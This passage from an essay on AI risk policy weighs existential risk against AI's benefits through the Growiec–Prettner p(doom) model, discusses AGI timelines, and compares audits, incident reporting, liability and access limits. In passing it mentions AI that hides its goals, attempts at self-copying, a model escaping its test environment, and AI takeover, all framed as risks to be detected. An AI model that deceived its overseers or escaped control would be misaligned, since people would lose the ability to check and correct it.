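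Governments and donors have given existential risk from AI unprecedented attention, and Thorstad thinks this calls for a correspondingly strong justification. He doesn't find one in the argument that AI will seek power. If his doubts justify a lower estimate of the risk, they also make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. He and Price can both be right, because Price discusses whether to take the danger seriously, while Thorstad discusses how large a response it warrants.

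### What risk is worth taking for faster growth?

AI's risks can also be weighed against its benefits. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk of extinction those benefits would justify. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for humanity. Without an AI takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year and there is no existential risk from AI. If AI takes over, the economy grows by 30% a year if the AI has the right goals, but everyone dies at once if it has the wrong ones.

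The planner measures well-being as

*u* = (*C*^(1 − *θ*) − 1) ÷ (1 − *θ*)

- *C* is consumption, as a multiple of the minimum that people need to survive.
- *θ* is risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

Adding up well-being over all future years, and giving less weight to later ones, produces a total *W*₀ for the safe world and *W*₁ for the fast-growing one. Extinction counts as zero. A gamble with a probability *p* of extinction is then worth (1 − *p*) × *W*₁, so the highest acceptable risk is

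*p* = 1 − *W*₀ ÷ *W*₁

These are the results if each year counts about 3% less than the one before:

| Risk aversion (*θ*) | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The results differ so much because of what wealth can add. When *θ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so fast growth keeps making life much better. When *θ* is 1.5, well-being can never rise above 2 however rich people become. People who are already close to that ceiling have little to gain from growth and everything to lose from extinction. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which fits most studies of how individuals behave, and conclude that AI of this kind should not go ahead unless the risk is below 0.28%. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, which is a slip.)

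The 0.28% figure also depends heavily on how far above subsistence people already live. The published results fit a starting level of about 47,000 times subsistence, which is unrealistic because it implies that someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. With a starting level of 50 times subsistence, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 9%. Risk aversion still makes a large difference, but 0.28% should not be used as a safety standard.

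The basic comparison leaves out longer lives, and Jones reports that in his earlier work fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality. The planner also can't choose to wait until the risk is lower, an option that the delay models examine.

No such planner exists. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders and company heads will probably make the real decision, and that they may fear existential risk much less than most people do or may feel that competition forces them to gamble. Even if the formula were reliable, it would not give those few people the right to choose for everyone else.

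### How the expected date changes the choice

If AGI is expected soon, that favours work that takes effect quickly, while a later date favours training people and building institutions. In an invented example, one measure lowers the risk from AGI by 10% as soon as it starts. A training programme for government inspectors lowers the risk by 30%, but only if AGI arrives after the eight-year programme ends.

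| Chance that AGI arrives within eight years | Average cut from the quick measure | Average cut from training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 24% |
| 67% | 10% | 10% |
| 85% | 10% | 4.5% |

Two governments with the same values and the same estimate of the danger should therefore choose differently if one expects AGI in three years and the other in thirty. If AGI is more dangerous when it comes early, the quick measure is worth somewhat more than the table shows.

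The date also affects how fast to spend. In Jones's model, the best amount is 16.9% of GDP a year if the danger is five years away and 10.2% if it is twenty years away. But the more distant danger justifies more spending in total, about two years' worth of GDP compared with 85% of one year's. A later date is therefore a reason to spread the work over more years, but not to delay starting it. Brauner and Chan note that even two decades is little time to create global institutions for governing AI.

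Shorter timelines have already changed what some people work on. Häggström writes that many in AI safety now think research isn't enough and developers may also need to slow down, because there is no convincing plan for alignment and less time to find one.

Extinction risk doesn't automatically come first even if AGI is near. If nothing a donor could fund would take effect in time, the money would do more good against a harm that people can still prevent. If AGI is far away, software like today's will be in use for longer, so a right to challenge an automated decision will protect more people. Some work is useful whenever AGI arrives, such as building societal resilience, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

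### Policies that serve both aims and policies that don't

Brauner and Chan argue that present harms and the risk of extinction have common causes. Developers don't know how to make AI reliably do what they intend, competition pushes organisations to use it before testing it properly, and they face too little accountability when it fails. Brauner and Chan suggest public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on AI's effects on society.

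The two problems do share causes, but one remedy doesn't always fix both. Predicting illness instead of cost could correct the biased hospital program, but changing what a program predicts wouldn't reveal an AI that hides its goals. Monitoring large amounts of computing power could reveal an attempt to train a superintelligence, but would miss most biased hiring software, which needs very little of it. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

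Independent audits are probably the best example of a shared policy, as long as the auditors look for both problems. To find discrimination, they need records of how a system treated different groups. To find deception or attempts at self-copying, they need time with the most capable models, including unreleased ones, and specialists who can design tests that a model won't recognise. A law that required "an audit" without defining it might result in only the first kind, which is cheaper.

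Incident reporting can also serve both aims, but only if the law covers both ordinary harms and near misses. Rules aimed mainly at catastrophes, like California's, leave out most present harms, while a rule that covered only injuries would miss a model that escaped its test environment without hurting anyone. Reports of both kinds would help victims now and help regulators identify companies that repeatedly ignore warnings.

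Liability, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause, works well for harms that a court can assess afterwards. It gives a company a reason to fix a biased program before anyone sues. It is much weaker against extinction, because there would be no court and nobody to compensate. Müller and Spielkamp observe that the danger of superintelligence costs companies nothing in the near term. Their profits are safe unless they lose control of the AI, and after that profits would no longer matter. Lawmakers could partly close this gap by fining companies for dangerous near misses or by requiring insurance before they train a risky system, though an insurer could not pay for the worst outcome either.

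Other policies help with one problem at the expense of the other, or compete for the same money and staff.

| Policy | Effect on present harms | Effect on extinction risk | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause in training the most capable models | Little effect on software already in use | Could allow time for safety research | Delays medical and other benefits |
| Research on controlling superintelligence | Some methods may improve current products | Could be large if the methods work | Uses skilled people who could fix current faults |
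| Compensation for people whom AI has wronged | Direct | Small, except as a deterrent | Uses money that could go to prevention |
| Refuges for survivors of a catastrophe | None | Could help civilisation recover | Costs people now and mainly benefits later generations |
| Limiting powerful models to a few approved companies | May reduce some misuse | Fewer groups could build a dangerous system | Concentrates power and makes outside checks harder |

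Limiting access is the hardest of these choices because it could reduce one existential risk and increase another. If fewer companies have dangerous models, there are fewer chances for an accident or theft. But if those companies or their governments later abused their power, citizens and rival developers would be less able to resist, and a permanent dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe. A government that chose this policy would need strong independent audits, which people harmed by AI today also need to prove their cases.
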